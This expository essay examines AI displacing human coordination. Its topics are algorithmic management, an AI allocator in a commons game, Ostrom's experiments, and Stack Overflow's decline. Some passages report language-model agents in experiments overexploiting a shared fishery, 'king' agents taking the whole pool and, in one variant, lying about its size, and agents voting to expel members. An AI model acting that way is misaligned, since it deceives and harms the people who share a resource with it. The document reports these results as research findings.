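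Both sides may be partly right. A manager can know that a particular team is slow today, and can also keep spare workers because the loss falls on another area. Amazon argues in its documents that it cannot measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers follow it. But if every warehouse had to follow it, Amazon could not compare the results with those of managers using their own judgment, which could show what the managers knew. Amazon could measure both by following the algorithm in some randomly chosen warehouses and the managers in others.

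### Bargaining among the managers

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, every partnership must include headquarters, so managers never deal with each other directly. The irrigation systems, however, depend on direct bargains, such as the exchange of labour for water on Nepal's canals. Because the model has no such bargains, their loss cannot appear in it as a drawback of central control.

The Shapley value also shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the two café owners could form a partnership, and an extra hour by one of them would then add β*v* without any help from headquarters. A manager now arrives to find only the other manager there one time in six, and arrives first one time in three. Under local ownership, the changing part of the reward becomes *v*/6 + β*v*/6 + α*v*/3. Under central ownership it stays at λ*v*/6, because managers who own nothing have nothing to run together.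 The condition becomes

λ > 1 + β + 2α

If working together adds nothing, β equals α and the condition reduces to the original one. With α = 0.2 and β = 1.2, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.6. If the managers could coordinate as well as headquarters does, β would equal λ and the condition could never hold. Central ownership could then be better only because it draws extra effort from headquarters.

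Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put headquarters in the middle because this reduces the number of communication links. By their count, 100 managers need 9,900 links if they all deal with one another, but only 100 if they go through a hub. A hub can also enforce agreements by cutting a manager off from the whole network. The savings in communication are a reason to have a centre, but they don't by themselves require it to own anything. In Bali's subaks, for example, farmers use water temples as hubs and keep their own fields.

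The override experiments have the same gap as the model. They measured outcomes such as profit, sales and inventory, but none reported whether staff shared information or helped one another less when an algorithm took over. Random assignment of products or stores could also hide such an effect, because the same buyers work with both groups. If buyers stopped exchanging tips about new parts, every store would do worse, and the measured difference between the groups might not change.

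## Experiments in which AI manages a shared resource

Unlike the company experiments, a laboratory game lets researchers assign whole groups at random to one way of making decisions and record everything the members do. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested an AI manager this way at Google DeepMind, using data from 4,952 people in Britain and the United States. The AI raised earnings well above what three simple formulas achieved. But the players could not talk or make rules, so the experiment does not show how an AI manager compares with people who organize themselves.

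### The game and the AI manager

Four strangers share a pool that holds at most 200 units. Each round runs as follows:

1. A manager, which is either a formula or the AI, offers each player some of the pool.
2. Each player keeps part of the offer and returns the rest.
3. The returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool.

The game ends after 40 rounds, or sooner if the pool runs out, and players do not know the number of rounds. They earn money for what they keep. If the manager hands out all 200 units and everyone keeps 29%, the remainder grows back to 200 and the pool can last indefinitely. With equal offers of 50, each player would keep about 14 units a round, so anyone who keeps the whole offer gains about 36 more at the group's expense.

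The formulas combine two ways of dividing the pool. A player's offer is

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*/*C*

where *R* is the size of the pool, *c* is what the player returned in the last round and *C* is what all four returned. The equal formula sets *w* to 1, which lets people live off the others' returns. The proportional formula sets it to 0, so a player who once returns nothing gets nothing from then on and can never get back in. The mixed formula sets it to 0.5.

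To build the AI manager, Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games in which people played under various formulas and an early AI. They trained neural networks to imitate those players, then used reinforcement learning to train the manager on games with the simulated players. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts towards those that raise a score. Here the score was the total that the players kept over 40 rounds, regardless of how evenly they shared it.

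In the first experiment, 40 new groups played under each manager. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality, from 0 when everyone earns the same to nearly 1 when one person earns everything.

| Manager | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal formula | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed formula | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional formula | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
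| AI | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

Total earnings under the AI were about 150% higher than under the proportional formula, the best of the three formulas. Earnings under the other two formulas were fairly equal mainly because the pool usually collapsed and nobody earned much.

It is less clear how often the AI kept all four players in the game. Koster and colleagues write that all four remained in 55% of its surviving games, which would be 36% of all its games and barely better than the mixed formula. But 26 games survived, and no whole number out of 26 rounds to 55%. The figure may instead be 55% of all 40 games, which is exactly 22.

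The AI divided the pool evenly when it was nearly full, but when the pool was low, it favoured the players who had returned the most. It often cut off a player who returned nothing, usually for only one to five rounds, and then made a generous offer to draw the player back in. This resembles the small first penalties that Ostrom found in long-lived arrangements for managing shared resources.

### A simple rule that did almost as well

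Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a formula that people could understand. They kept the earlier equation but let *w* depend on the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)^22

The high power means that the manager shares equally only when the pool is almost full.

| Units in the pool | *w* | Offer to a player who returned nothing last round |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
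| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 160 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

In a second experiment, the rule and the AI both produced higher earnings than the proportional formula, and their earnings did not differ significantly. The rule produced more equal earnings than the AI. Koster and colleagues then retrained the AI on more games and compared it with the rule in 80 groups each. The new AI produced slightly higher total earnings than the rule, but they were again less equal.

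Players clearly preferred the rule to the AI. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. They may have preferred it partly because the instructions explained how the rule worked but said only that the AI aimed to make players as much money as possible. Still, a group could have gotten the AI's main benefit by adopting the rule without the AI. Koster and colleagues themselves suggest using machine learning to inform policymakers instead of replacing them.

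The retrained AI also kept working as people got used to it. When groups played three games in a row, their earnings rose from the first game to the third with the AI but fell with the proportional formula.

A later simulation extends the idea to people who belong to several overlapping pools. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) trained an AI planner that brought cooperation close to 100%, compared with about 50% under proportional sharing. They too reduced the planner to simpler rules, one of which protects people with few connections from poverty, rewards contributions from those with a moderate number, and redistributes from those with many. No humans took part, and the simulated people changed strategy by a fixed formula based on payoffs, so the result shows only that such rules can work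 on people who behave that way.

### What groups achieve by talking

In laboratory experiments, people who can talk to each other do much better than people who can't, even without a manager. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested agreements alone, penalties alone and the two together in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Ostrom (2002) gives the figures from this research in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*.

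Eight people each received tokens every round and divided them between a common pool and an alternative that paid a fixed return. The pool's yield followed a quadratic curve, so its net gain over the alternative was proportional to *X*(72 − *X*), where *X* is the group's total investment in the pool. The group therefore earned most when it invested 36 tokens. A person who invested *x* tokens received a share of the gain proportional to *x*(72 − *X*). If the other seven each invest 8, that share is proportional to *x*(16 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is also 8. If all eight do this, the group invests 64 tokens and earns 512/1,296, or about 39.5%, of the best possible gain.

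The same formula explains why people with more tokens find it harder to cooperate. Suppose the other seven people invest a total of 31 tokens and the eighth invests 5, which brings the group to the ideal total. The eighth person gains 36 per token, or 180. With 10 tokens, that person could raise the gain to 310 by investing them all; with 25, they could raise it to 420 by investing 20.

The table shows the average results for groups whose members had 25 tokens each, as a percentage of the best possible net gain.

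| Condition | Gain | Gain after fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | – |
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | – |
| Fines imposed by the experimenters, no talking | 37% | 9% |
| Fines imposed by the experimenters, one discussion | 85% | 67% |
| Fines adopted by the group's own vote after a discussion | 93% | 90% |

In the conditions with fines, any player could pay a fee to fine another. Without discussion, players fined each other so often that they ended up worse off than with no fines. Groups that talked and then voted for fines broke their agreements only 4% of the time. The 93% figure covers only groups that chose to have fines, and those groups may already have been more cooperative. With 10 tokens each, groups that could talk repeatedly reached 99% of the maximum, compared with 34% for groups that could not.

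Talking seems to help mainly by building trust and letting people criticize those who break a promise. Ostrom describes an experiment in which Moir told players exactly which joint strategy would earn the group the most, and this changed their behaviour for only one round. In Koster and colleagues' last experiment, players under the proportional formula were likewise told in the instructions that keeping 29% would sustain the pool, but their earnings still fell from game to game. An AI adviser that only announced the best catch or water share might do little for a group whose members did not trust each other.

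The evidence for fines is weaker than the evidence for talking. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a later experiment in which letting players punish each other raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not they could also talk. Discussion and informal agreements were significantly more effective.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have compared an AI allocator with groups that could talk and make their own rules. Koster and colleagues deliberately studied what a manager can achieve when people cannot organize themselves. That is a reasonable question for a public fund whose recipients never meet, but it leaves out the organizing that subaks and canal committees do. None of the groups in the study controlled the pool, either. Even without the AI, the researchers used a formula they had chosen to set what each player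 was offered.

The size of the gains cannot show whether discussion or AI management is better, because the baselines and the games differed. Repeated discussion more than tripled the net gain in Ostrom's table, compared with a condition with no management at all. The AI multiplied earnings by about 2.5, compared with a formula that already punished free riders. Koster's pool also carried over from round to round, so early greed could destroy it, whereas the payoffs in each round of the older experiments did not depend on earlier rounds.

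### Language models sharing a fishery

In other experiments, AI agents use the shared resource themselves. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. In the lake version, each agent privately decides how many tonnes of fish to catch each month. The simulation then reveals the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the stock stays at 100 tonnes. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes, then 40, and runs out in the third month.

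Most of the 15 models emptied the resource quickly. The best, GPT-4o, kept it from running out for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Among the more successful models, agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk to each other. Adding one selfish newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents reduced their survival rate to 33%.

Reminding the agents how much everyone could take before the resource shrank lengthened survival by four months on average. The 2024 models often failed because they had not worked out the consequences of their actions, but Moir's human players failed even after getting similar information, which they soon ignored. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for people in tests of whether an AI manager would work in a village.

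Newer experiments study groups with unequal power. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with 280 people, who cooperated less when one member had power over the pool than when all were equal. In Borah's version, four agents share a pool for up to 12 rounds without talking. A "boss" takes last but has the same limit as the others, while a "king" takes last and can take everything left. In the final variant, the king can also lie about how much is in the pool. The table gives the percentage of each model's five runs in which the pool survived.

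| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o survived every run in which it played as an equal, but only about half of its GovSim runs, so the design of the game matters as well as the model. Ignorance no longer explains the failures, because the pools of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, collapsed within a round or two under a king even though it answered every test question about sustainable catches correctly. Koster's AI manager could keep nothing for itself, so it lacked the king's incentive to take too much. An allocator working for a company that profits from the pool would be closer to the king's position.

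Borah's results also include a narrow measure, an "efficiency" score that rewards agents for extracting as much as the pool can sustain, even though the payoffs make a group richest when it takes nothing. An optimizer trained on this score would learn to leave the group poorer. When the agents were equals, the GPT-5 groups got a perfect efficiency score and earned $925, while the GPT-4o groups scored 0.81 and earned $1,052.

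It is unclear whether models that reason at length before acting cooperate better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that such models contributed less than others to a common fund. But extended reasoning helped in a 2026 fishery experiment where agents could make laws.

### Agents that choose leaders and write laws

Some institutions seem to help language-model agents. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim. Candidates propose a plan, the other agents vote, and each agent still decides its own catch. Elected leadership increased the agents' total welfare by 55% and survival time by 129%, and did better than fixed leaders or no leaders.

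Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write laws as computer code and enact them by majority vote. Each agent needed seven fish a round from a shared lake to survive. When the lake could supply 50 fish and the group needed 35, nobody starved in 75% of runs with lawmaking and 52.5% of runs without it. With 40 runs in each condition, this difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

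When the sustainable catch fell to 28, enough for four of the five agents, groups with laws avoided starvation in 2.5% of runs, and groups without laws never did. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised the figure to 15%, which was not a significant improvement. Extended reasoning and a reserve of 100 units each raised it to 27.5%. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning expelled members, whereas 10 of the 11 with a reserve kept all five. Groups that expelled members still counted as successful because an expelled agent has not starved.

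The wording of a proposal also affected whether agents approved it. In a controlled test, agents approved an expulsion law 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the same law would take effect later. People who let an AI system draft rules for a shared resource would need to see whom those rules could harm, including in future circumstances.

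### What a decisive experiment would look like

The missing comparison needs human groups that can govern themselves. Researchers could adapt Koster's game to last 60 rounds and assign groups at random to five conditions:

1. Players talk and vote on how to divide the pool and punish free riders, without AI.
2. The AI divides the pool, and players cannot talk.
3. The AI divides the pool, and players can talk but cannot change its decisions.
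4. The AI proposes a division, which players can discuss, change or reject.
5. Players govern themselves for 20 rounds, the AI takes over for the next 20, and the players then get control back.

The last condition tests displacement directly. If its groups do worse in their final 20 rounds than groups that governed themselves throughout, the AI's period in charge has damaged their cooperation. Both conditions would have to start those rounds with equally full pools, so that a difference in stock was not mistaken for a loss of cooperation.

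The game should also include a need that doesn't appear in the AI's data. In some rounds, for instance, one player could have an emergency that makes each unit worth three times as much, and the others would learn of it only if that player told them. Half the groups should play without emergencies, because otherwise the design would favour talking. The AI would need training on games in which people talk, and including a version that can read the discussion would make the test fairer to the AI.

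Such an experiment is feasible. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 60% to 80% of groups requires about 80 groups per condition. Testing five conditions, each with and without emergencies, would require 3,200 people, fewer than Koster and colleagues used.

Researchers should record how players treat one another as well as what they earn. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated two-person cooperation game, most of them with GPT-5.2. A single chat beforehand raised cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%. But people tended to cooperate with the AI whatever it did, while they reciprocated a human partner's choices. If people kept that habit when sharing a canal or fishery with neighbours, they might be slower to confront one who took too much.

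## AI assistants and the decline of public question-and-answer sites

Programmers who get stuck often need help from someone who has solved the same problem. From 2008, many asked for it on Stack Overflow, a public website where volunteers answer programming questions. They posted about 207,000 questions there in March 2014 and 969 in September 2026. Nobody ordered them to leave, and most probably found it easier to ask an AI assistant, which makes this the clearest recent case of a bypass.

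### How the site coordinated volunteers

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) describes how Stack Overflow works. Someone posts a question with up to five tags, such as the name of a programming language. Other people write answers and debate them in comments. Registered users vote posts up or down, which affects where a post appears in search results and how many reputation points its author earns. A good record can help a programmer find work because it is evidence of skill.

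The site needed no manager to assign questions. Tags helped volunteers find questions they could answer, votes helped readers judge the answers, and reputation rewarded the people who wrote them.

Stack Overflow's users built an archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, which anyone can read and reuse. According to the German technology site KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), someone who ran into a problem two years after it was answered could find the old answer, along with objections to it and a warning that it no longer worked in newer versions. An AI assistant's answer stays in one person's chat history, so five colleagues with the same problem may each ask separately and get slightly different answers.

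### The fall after ChatGPT

In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, weekly posts on Stack Overflow, counting both questions and answers, fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. The weekly total had already been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016.

To isolate ChatGPT's effect, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, many of whom lived where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two covered university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT then did badly. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change on one site with the change on the others over the same weeks:

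log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (Stack Overflow after ChatGPT)

The site effect accounts for differences in size between sites, and the week effect accounts for holidays and other events that affect every site. The estimate of β was −0.163, which means that Stack Overflow had 15% fewer posts than expected over the six months (1 − e^(−0.163) ≈ 0.15). The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound, because some users of the comparison sites probably turned to ChatGPT too.

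Only one site in the comparison was heavily exposed to ChatGPT, so any other problem there at the same time would look like ChatGPT's effect. But posts fell most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had more training data, and a general problem with the site would not obviously produce that pattern. The estimated 10% fall in questions alone is less certain than the estimate for all posts.

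ChatGPT reduced posting by experienced users as well as beginners. Posts fell by 8% among first-time users, about 22% among people with 1 to 100 earlier posts, and 15% among people with more than 100. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering had become less rewarding because fewer people would see the answers. If so, each departure gave the remaining volunteers less reason to stay. A study by Burtch and colleagues found a similar overall decline but a sharper fall among new users, so it is still unclear which users left first.

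Average votes per post barely changed, which suggests that the site lost good questions along with poor ones. Sharma and Li found a more favourable pattern, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* Questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. In absolute numbers, the site lost about six questions on existing topics for each additional question that combined topics in a new way. A question on an existing topic can still be about a new problem, and researchers estimate that only about 3% of posts were duplicates.

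### How much of the decline AI caused

KIberblick gives later figures from Stack Overflow's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The recent counts are rough. *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), from the marketing news site PPC Land, used the same database two months earlier and found 3,314 questions for December 2025. The later count was higher. The database omits deleted questions, but this cannot explain the increase because deletions can only lower a count. These discrepancies are tiny compared with the overall fall.

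The number of questions had already fallen by 47% between the 2014 peak and ChatGPT's release. Between 2020 and 2022, the yearly total dropped by about 15% a year. If that rate had continued, people would still have posted about 58,000 questions in September 2026. Even at that fast pace, the earlier trend would account for less than half of the fall since November 2022.

AI is the most likely cause of most of the remaining decline. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Some of the loss is probably indirect, because people have less reason to ask questions on a site with fewer volunteers.

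Many users blame the moderators, who closed questions quickly, marked them as duplicates and could be harsh with beginners. PPC Land cites a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. But people made these complaints for years while still asking more than a million questions a year, so moderation doesn't explain why the collapse came when it did. It may help explain the speed, because people who had put up with an unfriendly site for lack of a good alternative could now ask an AI assistant that wouldn't close their questions as duplicates. The strict rules did have a purpose, since duplicates make an archive harder to search.

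Stack Overflow replied to reports of its death in October 2026. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's argument that people now reach the same knowledge in other ways. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers. The old archive is clearly still useful, and the number of new questions does not measure how many people read it. But 969 questions a month, spread over every programming language, are too few to keep it up to date.

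### How common knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues use Stack Overflow to illustrate their model of a bypass. A programmer fixing a crash needs general knowledge of the language and specific knowledge of the program that crashed. The model assumes that specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. AI advice gives people less reason to put effort into learning, so they add less to the general knowledge everyone shares. This shared knowledge needs constant additions because some of it goes out of date as the world changes, and each new group of people starts with whatever is left.

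People ignore the benefit of their learning to others, because each person's contribution to the common stock is too small to affect their own results. If *X* is the stock of general knowledge, *A* is what everyone's learning adds and *S* is how fast the world changes, the next period's stock *X′* is given by

1/*X′* = 1/(*X* + *A*) + *S*

Suppose *S* is 0.1 and *A* is 5. A knowledge stock of 5 then stays at 5, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI halves the contributions to 2.5 and nothing else changes, the stock settles at about 3.9, a loss of only about a fifth.

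A collapse requires another feedback loop, in which shrinking general knowledge makes learning about one's own situation less useful, so people put in even less effort. Whether this loop drives general knowledge to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its payoff falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the payoff cuts effort by about a third.

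The critical elasticity is 4 because of how effort responds when the stock of knowledge is already small. Halving the stock then cuts the contributions needed to maintain it to a quarter and the payoff from learning to about 71% of its previous level. With an elasticity of 4, effort falls to 0.71⁴, or about a quarter, matching the fall in the contributions needed. With a higher elasticity, effort falls by more than that and the remaining knowledge disappears.

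The model has three possible outcomes:

- If elasticity is below 4, knowledge settles at a positive level, but more accurate AI lowers that level.
- If elasticity is above 4 and AI is only moderately accurate, a large stock of knowledge survives and a small one collapses.
- If elasticity is above 4 and AI accuracy passes a threshold, knowledge collapses however much there was at the start.

Better AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, even though each person benefits from using it. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could prevent a collapse by suspending AI advice until knowledge recovers, then permanently capping its accuracy. Choosing the right cap would be very hard. By their formulas, the best accuracy for a very large community at risk of collapse is more than 80% of the level that causes the collapse, and nobody has measured that level. Their other remedy,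 helping people pool what they learn, always improves welfare in the model and avoids the risk of setting the cap too high.

### Whether the model describes programming

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured the elasticity that the collapse depends on. It probably varies by occupation. Doctors and engineers, for example, have to keep learning to satisfy licensing bodies and avoid liability, whatever an AI system can tell them. Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the elasticity by following teams that adopt AI at different times and counting their public contributions. They recommend separating people who contribute less from people who stop, because they expect the second group to matter more.

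They also object that the main model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although AI has predicted protein structures that biologists everywhere can use. AI could also make it easier to turn a private fix into public documentation. In an extension by Acemoglu and colleagues where AI does add general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate AI advice still reduces it. A large enough contribution from AI could outweigh that loss.

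Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model replaces everyone at once with an identical new group. Real generations overlap, and older people can pass on what they know. Passing on knowledge this way could slow a collapse, but experienced programmers can teach in public only if they still have a place to do it and people who want to learn from them.

Stack Overflow's decline is good evidence that AI reduces contributions, the first part of the model, but much weaker evidence that knowledge itself is shrinking. Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot count them. The discussions do not seem to have simply moved to GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. *Coding Alone?* reports that programmers' output there has become less closely tied to their participation in public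 reviews, comments and discussions.

AI's coding ability has so far improved despite the decline of public question-and-answer sites. The best model in 2024 solved 1.96% of the problems in a test drawn from real GitHub projects, while a leading model in early 2026 solved 74.2%. This counts against the fear that AI systems would soon stagnate without fresh questions and answers to learn from, although the test may not show how well they handle new programming tools. The improvement does not refute the collapse model, in which AI's accuracy stays fixed and the danger is that people lose the general knowledge they need to use its advice. Testing that model would require measuring what programmers understand.

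### Open-source software

Programmers also share finished code as open-source software, which anyone may use and change. The maintainers who look after it are often not paid directly, but they may gain a reputation, job offers or consulting work when users read their documentation, report bugs and ask questions.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when users let an AI agent choose and assemble open-source packages for them. The agent makes software cheaper to build, which encourages people to create more of it. But users may never visit a package's website or even learn its name, so its maintainer gets less in return. In the model, when maintainers depend on such contact for their rewards, widespread use of AI agents reduces the number of packages, their average quality and welfare, despite the gain in productivity.

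In their model, a user's expected benefit is *q* × *u* × *m*^(1/σ), where *q* is the average quality of packages, *u* is how much use people get from each one, *m* is the number available and σ measures how easily one package can replace another. Suppose σ is 3, quality does not change and AI makes every package 20% more useful. Users then gain overall even if some packages disappear, as long as the loss is less than about 42%.

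Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages, is an example of a project losing contact with its users. Its creator reported in 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever were using it. The drop in visits probably doesn't explain all of the lost revenue, because revenue fell by about twice as much. Customers may also have started getting from AI what they used to buy from Tailwind. Projects that sell support contracts to large companies should be less affected, since those customers don't usually find them through the documentation.

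The result also depends on who uses AI. Koren and colleagues find that AI increases both the number and quality of packages if only professional developers use it and the people who use the finished software still deal with maintainers directly. Paying maintainers in another way could also help, but the researchers calculate that the payment per user would have to stay very close to its current level to prevent a large decline.

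AI-written bug reports use up maintainers' attention, which is a common-pool resource because anyone can submit a report and each one takes time to check. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year were worthless AI-written text. Each report occupied three or four people, sometimes for hours. Only about 5% of all the reports described a genuine vulnerability, so humans must have written many of the invalid ones, and AI added to an existing burden. Writing a convincing report used to take enough work to discourage some people from sending a bad one. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports, which removed one reason to send them in bulk.

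But AI can also find real bugs. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl's maintainers a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, and they fixed dozens of them. Reports like these help everyone who uses the program, as long as the maintainers have time to check them and fix the bugs.

### What AI can supply instead

For someone with a broken program, getting an answer within seconds is better than waiting for a stranger to reply. Kallel and El Louadi cite field studies in which AI helped customer-support staff resolve problems faster and helped professionals write faster and better. Koren and colleagues cite research on GitHub that associates adopting AI with 3.6% more code contributions per quarter. If programmers spend the time they save on harder problems and publish the results, shared knowledge could grow.

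AI systems may also take over some of the work of sharing knowledge. They can learn from documentation, public code and their users' corrections. But as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, corrections made in a private chat belong to the company that runs the system. They may improve that company's next model without helping anyone else. Stack Overflow is testing a public alternative, Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents can share solutions and check one another's. This could restore the shared record, though volunteers would no longer learn from one another by writing it.

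If AI does replace these sites, several specialized systems may work better than one general system. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. In their model, systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning in every environment they considered. Replacing them with a single global system made people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

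## How to find working coordination before changing it

Planners in Bali and at Chiregad in Nepal replaced existing arrangements without finding out what those arrangements did. Before introducing an optimizer, people can look for working coordination by measuring patterns in what participants do, asking and watching them, working out what they have preserved, and examining rules that seem to have no purpose. Each method can miss coordination, and some can also indicate it where none exists.

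### Patterns in behaviour

If neighbours adjust to one another, knowing what one of them does helps to predict what the next one does. Lansing and colleagues measured this in their satellite images of Balinese rice fields with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the state of one place reduces uncertainty about another. It suits categories such as "flooded" and "drained", which have no numerical value. For places a distance *d* apart, the correlation is

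C(*d*) = (1/*N*) × Σ P(*X*,*Y*) log₂[P(*X*,*Y*) / (P(*X*)P(*Y*))]

Here P(*X*,*Y*) is the share of pairs in which one place is at stage *X* and the other at stage *Y*, while P(*X*) and P(*Y*) are the separate shares of each stage. The sum covers every combination of stages. *N* is the uncertainty about a single place's stage, so C is 1 when one place's stage completely determines the other's and 0 when the two are unrelated.

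Lansing and colleagues compared pairs of pixels within an image, but the arithmetic also works for two fields observed over many seasons. Suppose each field's farmer plants either early or late.

| How the two fields relate | Both early | Both late | One early, one late | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Usually the same | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Unrelated | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.00 |
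| Always opposite | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Both always early | 100% | 0% | 0% | undefined |

In the second row, the sum is 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4), or 0.28. Fields that always do the opposite of each other score as high as fields that always match, which is useful because taking turns is also a form of coordination. The last row shows a serious gap in the formula. When every field follows one calendar, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so *N* is zero and the formula has no defined value, even though the farmers may be coordinating perfectly.

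A high score can also arise without any cooperation. Suppose the rains come early in half of all seasons, and two farmers who have never spoken each follow the rain nine times out of ten. They plant at the same time in 82% of seasons, giving a correlation of 0.32, higher than in the second row of the table. An investigator can check for shared rain by comparing only seasons with the same rain. In early-rain seasons, each of these farmers plants early 90% of the time whatever the other does, so the correlation disappears. But the investigator would need to repeat the check for every other shared influence, such as a seed dealer, a ministry order or a forecast that reaches everyone's phone.

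A power law in patch sizes has the same weakness. Branching streams form many small basins and few large ones, so farmers who each followed their own stream might produce a similar spread of sizes. The simulated farmers in the lattice model also produce the pattern by copying neighbours, without agreeing on anything.

Lansing and colleagues suggest that correlations in any landscape people have shaped will reveal something about the scale at which they manage it. They summarize that scale as a correlation length:

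ε = √(Σ *d*²C(*d*) / Σ C(*d*))

In the Gianyar region, farmers' schedules typically remain related over a distance of 373 metres, but this distance doesn't mark the edge of any group. It may also depend on how large an area the image covers, because the correlation falls off slowly and distant pairs therefore count heavily in the formula. The images are better for deciding where to ask questions. A place where the correlation drops sharply, although the soil and rain stay the same, could be the boundary between two groups of farmers who hold separate meetings.

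### Asking people and watching them

Ostrom's eight features of long-lived arrangements can serve as a checklist for those visits. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested the features against 77 cases from forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. They split three of the eight in two, making eleven questions. The table shows how often the answer was yes, leaving out cases where the original study did not provide an answer.

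| Question | Successful cases | Failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Is it clear who may use the resource? | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Is it clear where the resource begins and ends? | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Do the rules for using it suit local conditions? | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Do people's benefits match what they contribute? | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Can most people affected by the rules help change them? | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
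| Does anyone monitor the users and the resource? | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Are the monitors users, or do they answer to users? | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Do penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence? | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Can people settle disputes quickly and cheaply? | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Do outside authorities accept the users' right to organize? | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Do small groups belong to larger ones? | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

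Some answers are much more informative than others. Monitors who answered to users were present in 93% of successful cases and 11% of failures. If these cases were typical, an investigator who began with even odds that an arrangement worked could raise that probability to about 89% after finding such monitors, but only to 57% after finding that small groups belonged to larger ones. The 89% estimate rests on just nine failed cases, however, and researchers who already knew that an arrangement had succeeded may have looked harder for its good features.

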